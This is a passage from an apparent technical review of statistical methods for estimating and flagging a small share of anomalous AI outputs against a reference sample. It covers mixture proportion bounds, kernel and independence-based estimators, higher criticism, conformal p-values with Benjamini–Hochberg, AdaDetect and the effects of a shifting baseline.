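With real samples the analyst has to allow for chance. Let uX be the fraction of unlabeled outputs that a detector leaves unflagged, and u0 the same fraction for normal outputs. Blanchard and colleagues show that every detector gives a lower limit,

π ≥ 1 − uX/u0.

For the detector in the earlier example, these fractions are 94.25% and 95%, which gives a limit of 0.79% when the true share is 1%. The limit is lower than the true share because some of the unflagged outputs are anomalies.

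To obtain a confidence bound, Blanchard and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to the estimate of uX and subtract another margin from the estimate of u0. If each margin is valid with 97.5% probability, the bound is valid with at least 95% probability. The bound is distribution-free, meaning that this guarantee holds for any P0, P1 and π. It doesn't require irreducibility either, because a lower bound on π* is also a lower bound on π.

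When π is small, a useful bound requires many outputs. For a detector fixed in advance and a million outputs in each sample, a standard margin (Hoeffding's inequality) is 0.15 percentage points, and the bound for this example is about 0.48%. With 100,000 outputs in each sample, the bound falls below zero and gives no evidence of anomalies. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so less cautious tests can detect the same anomalies with far fewer outputs.

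Blanchard and colleagues also let the analyst choose the best detector after seeing the data, which requires a margin that covers all the available detectors. For linear classifiers with 100 features and a million outputs, their formula gives a margin of about 11 percentage points, which is far too wide for shares near 1%. An analyst can avoid this by training a detector on part of the data, then fixing it and using the rest to calculate the bound.

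The best detector for this purpose should leave unflagged a group of outputs that is as free of anomalies as possible, even if it flags most normal outputs, so it may be poor at finding anomalies. But if the unflagged group is very small, chance dominates the ratio uX/u0. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, under irreducibility, the best bound converges to the true share if the set of available detectors becomes more flexible as the samples grow.

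If the bound is above zero, the analyst can also conclude, with the stated confidence, that the unlabeled sample contains anomalies, provided that normal behaviour hasn't changed.

### Why there is no general upper bound

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the only distribution-free upper bound on the anomalous share is essentially 100%, even under irreducibility.

The proof compares two systems. Suppose that one in a billion normal outputs contains a certain odd phrase. The first system produces only normal outputs, so a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly not include the phrase. The second system produces only anomalous outputs, which are distributed like normal ones except that they never contain the phrase. These anomalies satisfy irreducibility, because outputs with the phrase are always normal. The two systems produce practically the same data, so a method that usually reports an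 upper limit below 100% for the first system will usually do so for the second too, even though the second system's true share is 100%.

The argument needs events of arbitrarily small probability under P0, which always exist if P0 has a continuous part. Blanchard and colleagues note that a useful upper bound is possible if the number of possible outputs is finite. With only types A, B and C, the analyst can measure every ratio. If there are no anomalies and each sample has 10,000 outputs, the 95% upper limit will typically be about 7%, mainly because of the uncertainty about type C. Lowering it to 1% takes about half a million outputs per sample. The limit applies to the true share only under irreducibility, because anomalies with the normal mix of types don't change the proportions.

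The exception hardly helps with text. The number of possible 100-token texts is finite, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it is 10^500, and nearly all of these texts are far too rare to appear in any sample. Grouping texts into a few types makes the bound usable, but then irreducibility has to hold for those types.

A comparison with the baseline can show that anomalies exist, but it cannot show that there are none. It can rule out that a specified fault affects a substantial share of outputs. Suppose tests with planted examples show that a detector flags 80% of outputs with a certain fault and 5% of normal outputs. If it then flags 10,000 reference outputs and 10,000 unlabeled outputs at the same rate, that fault probably affects less than about 0.7% of the unlabeled outputs. The calculation gives no such limit for faults whose detection rate is unknown.

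The impossibility result also means that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence for all cases. Blanchard and colleagues show that for any estimator and any fixed sample sizes, some combination of P0, P1 and π makes the average error at least one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. Their convergence result still holds, because the estimate eventually approaches the true share in any one case, but nobody can tell in advance how much data that will take.

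The estimate can approach the true share slowly when normal and anomalous scores have similar distributions. For example, irreducibility holds if both follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for normal scores and 0.5 for anomalous ones. Only about one in 740 normal outputs scores below −3, but anomalous outputs are still 17% as likely as normal ones to do so. An estimate based on scores below −3 therefore misses 17% of the true share, and a lower cutoff would require more data.

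Known convergence rates require stronger assumptions. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that under the anchor-set condition, the error of an estimator based on the minimal-share formula shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample. However, searching over all the relevant sets is impractical with more than a few features.

### Kernel mean estimation

Ramaswamy and colleagues replace this search with a calculation that a computer can do efficiently. It begins by rearranging the mixture model. For a candidate share q, the distribution left over for the anomalies is

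[PX − (1 − q)P0]/q.

In the example where 2% of outputs are anomalous and all the anomalies are of type C, different candidates leave the following mixes.

| Candidate share q | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | −60% | −30% | 190% |

If the anomalous share is assumed to be 4%, subtracting the normal outputs leaves a valid probability distribution that still includes some normal behaviour. Assuming 1% subtracts more normal outputs than the sample contains, so some of the resulting probabilities are negative. The true share is the smallest candidate that leaves a valid distribution.

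For text features with many dimensions, the analyst can't list all the types and check for negative values, so the method uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Averaging the kernel over a sample gives the kernel mean, a function that represents the whole distribution. The distance between two kernel means measures how different the distributions are.

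The method has the following steps:

1. Calculate the kernel means of the reference sample and the unlabeled sample.
2. For a candidate q, combine them with weights 1/q for the unlabeled sample and −(1/q − 1) for the reference sample. This gives the kernel mean of the remainder.
3. Find the closest kernel mean that belongs to a possible distribution. The program considers all weighted averages of the observed outputs whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, which makes this a standard optimisation problem (a quadratic program).
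4. Record the distance. With unlimited data and under suitable assumptions, it is zero for candidates at or above the true share and positive for smaller ones.
5. Use a binary search on 1/q to find where the distance begins to rise steeply.

The distance rises gradually near the true share, so an estimate based on it is sensitive to the exact cut-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues look for a steep slope instead, because the slope changes more abruptly. They still choose the slope threshold by rule of thumb. One version uses 1/√n, and another uses a weighted average of the slopes at the two ends of the range.

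The guarantee depends on a softer version of the anchor-set condition, called separability. It requires a smooth score that is close to its minimum for nearly all anomalies but higher on average for normal outputs, by a margin α. If the anomalies' average score is exactly at the minimum, the error shrinks as 1/√n. Otherwise, some error may remain however much data there is, although a sufficiently flexible kernel can make it arbitrarily small.

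Small shares are difficult for this method too. The published program searches values of 1/q only up to 10, so it can't return an anomalous share below 10%. Users can raise the limit, but the theorem then requires much more data. With a margin α of 1 and 95% confidence, its conditions require at least a million outputs in each sample when the true share is 10%, and about 100 million when it is 1%. These are worst-case figures, and the method may work with fewer outputs. Later estimators often use a neural network's scores instead of a kernel, but most still estimate the minimal share.

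### Independence instead of irreducibility

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to restrict the form of the anomalies' distribution. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) assumes that the ratio between the two classes' densities is built from separate functions of each feature. Mixing normal behaviour into the anomalies' distribution generally produces a ratio that no longer has this form, so only one share fits. The estimate may be wrong if the true ratio does not have the assumed form.

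The method in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) relies on a pair of features. If the reference sample is purely normal, the two features must be independent of each other among the anomalies, but they may be related among normal outputs. As in the kernel method, the analyst subtracts normal behaviour for each candidate share, but here looks for the candidate at which the two features become independent in the remainder.

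Suppose 20% of normal answers contain a link, 20% contain a table and 10% contain both. Among anomalies, links and tables each appear in half the answers and are independent, so 25% contain both. If anomalies make up 2% of the unlabeled sample, then 20.6% of all answers in the sample contain a link, 20.6% contain a table and 10.3% contain both.

| Candidate share | Link in remainder | Table in remainder | Both, if independent | Both, actual |
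|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 67% | 67% | 44% | 33% |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4% | 35% | 35% | 12% | 17.5% |

The last two columns agree only if the anomalous share is 2%. Irreducibility fails in this example because anomalies have every combination of the two features, and the minimal-share formula gives only 1.3%. The condition for independence is a quadratic equation, which can have a second plausible solution. Hirose and colleagues suggest using different functions of the features to choose between the two solutions.

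The method's answer is no longer guaranteed to be a lower limit on the anomalous share. It would return 1.6% if 28% of the anomalies contained both a link and a table, instead of 25%, and 2.4% if 22% did. Its sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, but when the share falls from 10% to 1%, keeping the same relative precision takes about 100 times as much data.

Hirose and colleagues found suitable pairs of features in two standard datasets, on breast cancer and on dry beans. With the unlabelled class at 50%, the average error was between 2 and 5 percentage points. However, they chose the pairs using labelled examples of that class, which someone looking for unknown misbehaviour wouldn't have. Their test of independence needs no labels. With two samples of 500 and class shares of 80% in one and 20% in the other, it detected a correlation of 0.2 in 57% of trials. With 2,000 per sample, it did so in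 99%. Detecting a correlation would be much harder with shares near 1%.

*Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026) extends the idea to several unlabeled samples that mix the same classes in different unknown proportions. None of the samples has to be pure. The method searches for weighted combinations of the samples, with negative weights allowed, in which two features are independent. The paper proves that under certain conditions every such combination is one of the original classes. The method can recover all the classes only if each class has at least one independent pair of features.

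One argument for assuming independence rather than irreducibility is that an analyst can check it. The two samples determine π* but not whether the true anomalies contain some normal behaviour, so they can't confirm irreducibility. To check independence, an analyst can take the remainder at the estimated share and test on fresh data whether its features are independent. Failing this check is evidence against the assumption, but passing doesn't prove it, since a wrong share could also produce independent features.

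The check is more informative when the features have more possible values. Kanamori and colleagues count (a − 1)(b − 1) conditions for independence when one feature has a possible values and the other has b. Two yes/no features give a single condition, which the analyst can often satisfy by adjusting the share, whether or not the true anomalies have independent features. Two features with three values each give four conditions, and a single adjustable share is unlikely to satisfy them all by accident.

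In theory, small departures from independence cause only small errors, but the bound on the error grows with the total size of the weights. With a pure reference sample, the weights are 2 and −1 when half the outputs are anomalous, and 100 and −99 when 1% are. A slight dependence that hardly matters at 50% could therefore ruin an estimate at 1%. Kanamori and colleagues tested their independence method on mixtures of two kinds of blood cell, and a version of Ramaswamy and colleagues' kernel method was more accurate at all four settings. The independence method did better against its competitors on some mixtures of three kinds.

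Features of a single model answer are rarely independent. Long answers tend to contain more code, more hedging and more formal language, and all of these vary with the question. Hirose and colleagues allow for this with a version in which two features need to be independent only when a third, such as the topic, is held fixed. But the third feature must account for all the dependence between the other two.

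A more promising case is a service that secretly sends some sessions to a cheaper model. An auditor could ask two fixed, unrelated questions in separate requests within each session. If one model handles the whole session and neither request affects the other, the two answers are independent given the model. Each feature would come from a different answer, so the wording of a question could not link them. The assumption would still fail if the service used two different cheaper models, because an unusual first answer would then be evidence of which one was answering the second. The method would also be useless if the service chose a model separately for each request, because the two answers would then be independent in the unlabeled sample whatever the share.

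## Mathematical limits on detecting and flagging a small share

An analyst can test whether any anomalies are present without assuming irreducibility or estimating π, but when the share is small, the test needs many outputs to distinguish the effect of the anomalies from chance.

### How many outputs a test needs

The detector in the earlier example flags 5% of normal outputs and 80% of anomalous ones, so if 1% of outputs are anomalous, its overall flag rate rises only from 5% to 5.75%.

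Let f0 and fX be the flag rates for normal and unlabeled outputs, and let each sample contain n outputs. The difference between the two observed rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √([f0(1 − f0) + fX(1 − fX)]/n). A one-sided test at the 5% level reports anomalies when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 of these standard deviations. For 90% power, the true difference has to lie another 1.282 standard deviations above that cut-off, or 2.927 in all. Solving for n gives

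n = 2.927² × [f0(1 − f0) + fX(1 − fX)] / (fX − f0)².

| Anomalous share | Flag rate in the unlabeled sample | Outputs needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | about 240 |
| 1% | 5.75% | about 15,500 |
| 0.1% | 5.075% | about 1.5 million |

The difference fX − f0 equals π × (80% − 5%). The formula divides by the square of this difference, so the number of outputs needed grows roughly as 1/π².

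The earlier calculation, which gave a power of 96% with 10,000 outputs, assumed that the analyst knew the false positive rate exactly. If the analyst instead estimates it from 10,000 reference outputs, the power drops to about 76%. With a very large reference sample, about 7,700 unlabeled outputs are enough for 90% power.

A stricter detector can reduce the required sample size much more. If it still caught 80% of anomalies but flagged only 0.5% of normal outputs, about 2,400 outputs in each sample would be enough. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying, 2018) proves a general rule for a known baseline. Counting flags detects anomalies reliably if n(fX − f0)²/fX grows without limit, and is useless if n(fX − f0)²/f0 shrinks to zero. When most flags are false, fX is close to f0 and the rule gives the 1/π² growth in the table. If almost no flags were false, fX would be roughly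 proportional to π, and n would need to grow only as 1/π.

A stricter threshold also misses more anomalies. The best compromise depends on how rare the anomalies are and how far their scores stand out, neither of which the analyst knows.

### The sparse-mixture model and its detection boundary

Yuri Ingster studied this problem in a simplified model in 1997, and Donoho and Jin developed the model further in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2004). Each of m outputs has one score. Normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalous scores follow the same curve but with mean μ. The displacement μ is therefore how far the average anomalous score lies above the average normal score, in standard deviations. The analyst knows the normal curve exactly.

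To study large samples, Ingster let the anomalies become rarer and their displacement grow slowly as m increases:

π = m^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln m).

A larger β means rarer anomalies, and a larger r means a larger displacement. The interesting range is β between 1/2 and 1, which for 10,000 outputs means from 100 anomalies down to one. If there are many more than √m anomalies, even comparing average scores can reveal them.

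The detection boundary is the smallest r at which any test can succeed as m grows:

- r = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1.

The best test's probabilities of a false alarm and a miss both approach zero above the boundary, but below it their sum approaches 1, which is no better than guessing.

The formula comes from counting scores above a threshold √(2q ln m). Ignoring factors that change slowly with m, about m^(1−q) normal scores exceed it, and this count varies by chance by about the square root of that number. If the threshold is above μ, the number of anomalies that exceed it is about m^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). Dividing the anomalies by the chance variation gives m to the power

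(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)².

Detection is possible if some q makes this exponent positive. The exponent is largest at q = 4r, where it equals r − (β − 1/2), and this gives the first part of the boundary. When r exceeds 1/4, setting q = 4r would put the threshold beyond almost every normal score. Raising q above 1 therefore has no benefit, and setting q = 1 gives the second part of the boundary.

Setting q = 4r puts the best threshold at 2μ, twice the typical anomaly's displacement. Anomalous scores are most common near μ, but the many normal scores there hide the surplus. Suppose a million scores include 1,000 anomalies with a displacement of 2. Above a threshold of 2, there are about 477 more scores than normal outputs alone would produce, with a chance variation of about 149. Above 3.5, the surplus is only 67, but the chance variation is 15, so the evidence is stronger.

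### Ten anomalies among 10,000 outputs

With ten anomalies among 10,000 outputs, π is 0.001, which equals 10,000^(−3/4), so β is 3/4. The boundary is at r = 1/4, which corresponds to a displacement of √(2 × 0.25 × ln 10,000) = 2.15 standard deviations.

Identifying the individual anomalies requires a larger displacement. The threshold must be high enough that false flags are few compared with the m^(1−β) anomalies, so q must exceed β. The threshold must also be lower than the typical anomaly, so q must be less than r. Both conditions can hold only if r exceeds β. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) gives the same boundary for separating useful from useless features in classification. For the ten anomalies, r = 3/4 corresponds to a displacement of 3.72.

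Both figures are limits for very large samples, and 10,000 outputs are too few for them to be accurate. We can check them with a simple test that reports anomalies if at least two scores exceed 4, which gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. The last column below gives the average number of anomalies that score above the threshold at which one in ten flagged outputs would be normal.

| Displacement | Power of the simple test | Anomalies found, out of 10 |
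|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 13% | almost none |
| 3.0 | 59% | about 1 |
| 3.72 | 96% | about 4 |
| 4.6 | nearly 100% | about 8 |

At the theoretical detection boundary, a displacement of 2.15, the simple test usually misses the anomalies. It needs a displacement of about 3.5 for 90% power. At the identification boundary, a displacement of 3.72, an analyst who accepts 10% false flags finds fewer than half of the anomalies. There is still a range in which the analyst can tell that anomalies are probably present but can identify hardly any of them, though it is narrower than the gap between the two boundaries.

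More data at the same share moves the detection boundary. A million outputs with 1,000 anomalies have the same share of 0.1%, but β is now 1/2 and the theoretical boundary is at r = 0. But convergence can be extremely slow close to the boundary. Donoho and Jin calculate an example with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is inside the detectable region. Even with a billion scores, the expected surplus at the best threshold is only 2.1 standard deviations, below their test's approximate cut-off of 2.5.

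### Higher criticism

The ideal test for this model requires knowing both the share and the displacement. Higher criticism requires neither, because it tries many thresholds and uses the one with the strongest evidence. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the idea with a researcher who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce an average of 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the difference between the actual and expected counts in standard deviations, which here gives −0.43. Donoho and Jin extended the calculation from the 5% level to all levels in a range.

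It has the following steps:

1. Convert each score to a p-value, the probability that a normal output would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th one p(i).
3. For each i, compare the fraction of p-values up to that point, i/m, with the fraction expected from normal outputs alone, p(i). The standardised surplus is √m × (i/m − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))).
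4. Take the largest surplus among the smaller half of the p-values, leaving out any p-value below 1/m.
5. Report anomalies if this maximum exceeds a cut-off obtained by simulating normal outputs.

If 25 of 10,000 outputs have p-values of 0.001 or less, when we would expect ten by chance, the surplus at that point is 100 × (0.0025 − 0.001)/√(0.001 × 0.999), or about 4.7. In simulations by Donoho and Jin, the 5% cut-off was 3.22 for 5,000 outputs and 3.26 for 25,000, so 4.7 is clear evidence of anomalies. Step 4 leaves out the smallest p-values because a single extreme normal score can dominate the result. Including them raises the cut-off for a 1% false alarm rate from about 4 to about 10.

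Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary. A test based only on the highest score matches this only when β is at least 3/4, as with ten anomalies in 10,000. With 100 anomalies in 10,000, the boundary is at a displacement of about 1.26 for the highest-score test and zero for higher criticism.

### Other baselines

These results do not require scores to follow a bell curve. Donoho and Jin find the same boundary, and find that higher criticism works as well, when non-anomalous scores follow an exponential distribution and anomalous scores follow a matching noncentral distribution. That model describes a search for hidden radio signals.

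Arias-Castro and Ying prove that higher criticism no longer reaches the best possible boundary when normal scores have a heavy tail, where the probability of a normal score above t falls only as a power of t. Very high normal scores are then fairly common, so many of the scores that higher criticism counts above a threshold are normal. Arias-Castro and Ying propose a scan statistic, which looks for a surplus of scores in any interval, not only in the upper tail. The scan can find a cluster of anomalies with similar scores even if many normal scores are higher.

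When normal scores have heavy tails, the scan can detect much smaller displacements than threshold tests can. Suppose normal scores follow a Cauchy distribution, for which the probability of exceeding t falls as 1/t. For ten anomalies in 10,000 outputs, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give a boundary of about 10 units of displacement for the scan and about 100 for threshold tests. In experiments with 30,000 scores, the scan did better than threshold tests with heavy tails but worse with light ones. The scan is slow because the number of intervals grows as the square of the number of outputs.

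In practice the analyst has to estimate the baseline, and the estimate is poorest in the far tail, where the most useful evidence lies. If normal scores follow the bell curve, only about one in 32,000 exceeds 4. A reference sample of 10,000 would usually contain no such score, so the analyst could not use it to estimate how rare they are.

A model of the baseline can fill the gap, but the result then depends on the model. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin compared the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. Since the textbook distribution often fits such data poorly, they rescaled the scores by their observed mean and standard deviation. The higher criticism statistic was 6.1. In simulations from a bell curve, the probability of a value this high arising by chance was about 0.00005. When they shuffled the actual data instead, it was about 0.01, or about 200 times higher.

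Estimating the p-values from one reference sample also makes them depend on each other. If that sample happens to contain few high scores, every unlabeled output looks more unusual than it is. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) calculate the effect on Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values. The correlation between any two of these logarithms is only 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of reference outputs used, but these correlations add up over many pairs. If the unlabeled sample is as large as the reference sample, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 12%. If it is three times as large, the rate is 20.5%.

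The published cut-offs for higher criticism also assume independent p-values. An analyst can instead derive a cut-off by pooling the two samples, repeatedly dividing the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and recalculating the statistic each time. This works because the original division is equivalent to a random one if all the outputs are normal. The scoring method must be fixed beforehand or rerun for each division.

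### Flagging outputs with a guaranteed false discovery rate

Higher criticism does not indicate which outputs to flag. Conformal p-values can serve that purpose, and they don't require a model of the baseline. The analyst sets aside part of the reference sample, the calibration outputs, and uses the rest to build a scoring rule. With n calibration outputs, the p-value of an unlabeled output is

p = (1 + number of calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

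If four of 999 calibration outputs score at least as high as an unlabeled output, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A normal output is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of itself and the calibration outputs, so its chance of being among the top five of 1,000 is also 0.5%. This holds even if the scoring rule is bad, though a bad rule will find few anomalies.

Flagging every output with a p-value below 0.005 would still produce about 50 false flags among 10,000 outputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure chooses the cut-off according to how many outputs fall below it. For m unlabeled outputs and a target false discovery rate α, it sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which

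p(k) ≤ αk/m.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of m p-values is at most αk/m, where α is the target share of normal outputs among those flagged. It then flags the k outputs with the smallest p-values. At this cut-off, normal outputs contribute at most about αk flags. For example, with 10,000 outputs and a target of 10%, the procedure flags ten outputs if the tenth smallest p-value is at most 0.0001 and no larger k meets its own limit. About one of the ten would be normal.

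The usual proof of the guarantee requires p-values that are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this kind of dependence. A chance shortage of high calibration scores tends to lower the p-values of normal outputs together, which leads to more flags, but the guarantee still holds. Mary and Roquain (2021) show in *Semi-supervised multiple testing* that the false discovery rate is at most α(1 − π), and equals α(1 − π) when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number.

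The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an analyst with an unlucky sample may have a higher false discovery rate for as long as they use it. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct larger p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration samples, although the procedure can find fewer anomalies with them. The guarantee also sets no minimum on how many anomalies the procedure finds. A procedure that never flags anything satisfies it, because a batch with no flags counts as having no false discoveries.

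### Why rare anomalies need a large reference sample

With n calibration outputs, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which it reaches when the output scores higher than every calibration output. To flag ten of 10,000 outputs at a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure needs ten p-values of at most 0.1 × 10/10,000 = 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration outputs. With 5,000, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002, so the procedure would have to flag at least 20 outputs or none.

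Mary and Roquain give the general rule that n should be at least about m/(αk), where k is the number of detectable anomalies. For the 10,000 outputs, this means 100,000 calibration outputs if only one is a detectable anomaly, or 1,000 if 100 are. When every anomaly is detectable, k equals πm and the rule becomes n ≥ 1/(απ), which depends on the share of anomalies but not on the size of the unlabeled sample.

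The minimum of 9,999 calibration outputs is enough only if the ten flagged outputs all score higher than every calibration output. A single calibration output with an unusually high score would block all ten flags. With 100,000 calibration outputs, up to nine could score higher than the flagged outputs without preventing the flags.

Other procedures need data too. Mary and Roquain prove that if the calibration sample is much smaller than the unlabeled sample, no method can both control the false discovery rate and match the performance possible with a known baseline in every case. Easier cases need much less data. In their simulations, five or ten calibration outputs were enough when a large fraction of the outputs were detectable anomalies, regardless of m. Their main application, a search for faint galaxies, had about 3.3 million candidates and a calibration sample of about the same size.

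### AdaDetect

Bates and colleagues' method builds its scoring rule from normal outputs alone, so it is a form of baseline-only detection. Training a classifier to tell the reference sample from the unlabeled sample, and then calibrating it on the same reference outputs, would not be valid. The classifier would have learned to give those outputs low scores, so new normal outputs would look anomalous by comparison.

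AdaDetect, the method of Marandon and colleagues, avoids this problem by hiding the calibration outputs among the unlabeled ones:

1. Divide the reference sample into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration outputs with the unlabeled outputs.
3. Train a classifier to tell the training part from the mixture, without indicating which outputs in the mixture are calibration outputs.
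4. Use the classifier's probability that an output belongs to the mixture as its score.
5. Compare the unlabeled outputs' scores with the calibration scores to obtain conformal p-values, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Since the classifier treats calibration outputs and normal unlabeled outputs the same way, any overfitting affects both equally. The calibration outputs dilute the anomalies. If there are as many calibration outputs as unlabeled ones, an anomalous share of 1% becomes 0.5% in the mixture. But the ideal ranking stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the anomalous share.

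The guarantee relies on exchangeability. Conditional on the anomalies, reordering the pooled reference outputs and normal unlabeled outputs must not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one baseline distribution satisfy this, as do some dependent outputs, such as those all shifted by the same random amount. The condition fails if the reference sample has one answer per prompt and the unlabeled sample has many answers to a few prompts, or if normal behaviour has changed. Weighted and localized conformal methods relax the condition for some kinds of distribution shift.

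Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect on six datasets with known anomalies. They did 100 runs per dataset, each with 5,000 reference items (1,000 of them for calibration) and 1,000 unlabeled items (100 of them anomalies). The target false discovery rate was 10%. The table gives the average percentage of anomalies found by an isolation forest, a baseline-only detector, and by AdaDetect with two standard classifiers.

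| Dataset | Isolation forest | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 85% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 (network traffic) | 56% | 99% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Musk (molecules) | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 3% | 52% |

The average false discovery rate was at or below the target in every case. Detectors that learned from the unlabeled sample found many more anomalies, but the choice of classifier mattered almost as much. On the digits, AdaDetect found 93% of the anomalies with a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. A baseline-only detector with the same kind of network found 3%, so a better representation of the images can't explain the improvement.

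The task in another test was to find variable stars, whose brightness changes, in a catalogue where their colours are similar to those of other stars. Half of the 100 unlabeled stars were variable. AdaDetect with a random forest found the most, while an older method that estimates the densities of both groups flagged no stars.

Anomalies are much easier to flag when they make up 10% or 50% of outputs than when they make up 1%. With 1,000 calibration outputs, 1,000 unlabeled outputs and a target false discovery rate of 10%, AdaDetect has to flag at least ten outputs or none. At a share of 1%, the batch contains only ten anomalies, so nearly all of them would have to score higher than every calibration output.

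The classifier also needs enough anomalies to learn from. For samples of similar size, Marandon and colleagues' bound on its shortfall grows with (1/π)√(V/m), as Blanchard and colleagues' bound does. Ignoring constants, the bound for a linear classifier with 100 features is useful only if the share is well above about 10% with 10,000 outputs, or 1% with a million. At smaller shares, AdaDetect's guarantee on false discoveries still holds, but it may find few anomalies.

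When anomalies are very rare, a simple baseline-only score may therefore work better than one learned from the unlabeled sample. Marandon and colleagues suggest including both kinds of score as candidates in a cross-validated version of AdaDetect. This version tries each score on part of the training data, picks the one that produces the most flags, and keeps the same guarantee. They had not fully tested this for very rare anomalies.

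## How a changed baseline misleads the methods

Most of the results so far assume that the normal part of the unlabeled sample follows the same distribution as the reference sample. AI services rarely meet this condition for long, because users change what they ask and companies update their models. A comparison of two samples can detect any difference between them, whether or not it is harmful.

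Suppose 60% of a system's normal answers are type A, 30% are type B and 10% are type C. A few months later there are still no anomalies, but new usage has moved the proportions to 57%, 32% and 11%.

| Type | Reference sample | Unlabeled sample | Ratio | Inferred anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 57% | 0.95 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 32% | 1.07 | 70% |
| C | 10% | 11% | 1.10 | 30% |

The lowest ratio is 0.95, so the minimal-share formula gives an anomalous share of 5%, although the true share is zero. Subtracting the supposed normal outputs leaves a valid distribution, 70% type B and 30% type C, which an analyst could easily mistake for the profile of a fault.

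Collecting more data only makes the false result look more certain. The distribution-free lower bound allows for sampling error but not for a change in P0. With 100,000 outputs in each sample, the bound calculated from type A is about 3.5% at a stated confidence of 95%.

Changes in rare types of output can cause much larger errors. If 1% of normal outputs are recipes and users stop asking for recipes, the ratio for recipes is zero and the formula gives an anomalous share of 100%, because it assumes that any normal outputs in the sample would include recipes at the usual rate. Estimates of how much text AI has written can be wrong for a similar reason if people's own vocabulary changes.

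Harmless change also undermines the guarantee on the false discovery rate. Suppose 1% of outputs are anomalous, another 1% come from a harmless new task, and both groups score higher than every calibration output. A procedure with a 10% target can then flag both groups, which would make about half of its flags false.

In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) set out to detect harmless changes with PU learning. In a search for misbehaviour, all of these detections would be false alarms. Their reference sample came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The changed images showed the same kinds of object but were newly collected photographs, paintings and sketches, blurred or noisy copies, or AI-generated pictures. When half the unlabeled images were changed, their method had an average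 AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the best of the earlier PU methods they tested. When only 5% were changed, their method's average was 0.92, and the earlier methods' averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.85.

### Four kinds of harmless change

Whether an analyst can separate a harmless change from anomalies depends on what has changed. In covariate shift, the prompts change but the distribution of answers to each prompt stays the same. In label shift, the known tasks become more or less common, but the distribution of outputs within each task stays the same. Users may also bring a new task, or the company may change the model.

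| Change | What stays the same | Can data alone separate it from anomalies? |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts (covariate shift) | Answers to any given prompt | Yes, if the analyst has the prompts and similar ones occur in the reference sample |
| Different mix of known tasks (label shift) | Outputs within each task | Yes, if the anomalies don't resemble a mix of the known tasks |
| New harmless task | Outputs on the old tasks | No, someone has to examine the new outputs |
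| Changed model | Possibly nothing | No, data can show that the answers changed but not whether the change is harmful |

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves that, without some assumption about how normal behaviour can change, no algorithm can be guaranteed to detect a new class better than chance, even when a perfect classifier exists.

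Suppose every reference output is of type A, and the unlabeled sample is half type B and half type C. Normal behaviour may have moved to type B, with the type C outputs being anomalies, or it may be the other way round. The data are the same in both cases but the correct labels are reversed, so an algorithm must be wrong on at least half the unlabeled outputs in one of the two cases. Type A is an anchor set, since it contains all the reference outputs and no anomalies, but it doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

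Chaudhari and colleagues make the problem solvable with two assumptions. First, every kind of normal output in the unlabeled sample must also occur in the reference sample, though perhaps much less often. Second, some available classifier must separate anomalies from normal outputs perfectly. With unlimited data, the anomalies are the outputs that have no counterpart in the reference sample. The first assumption fails when the unlabeled sample includes outputs from a harmless new task, and the second when a fault is hidden in ordinary-looking answers.

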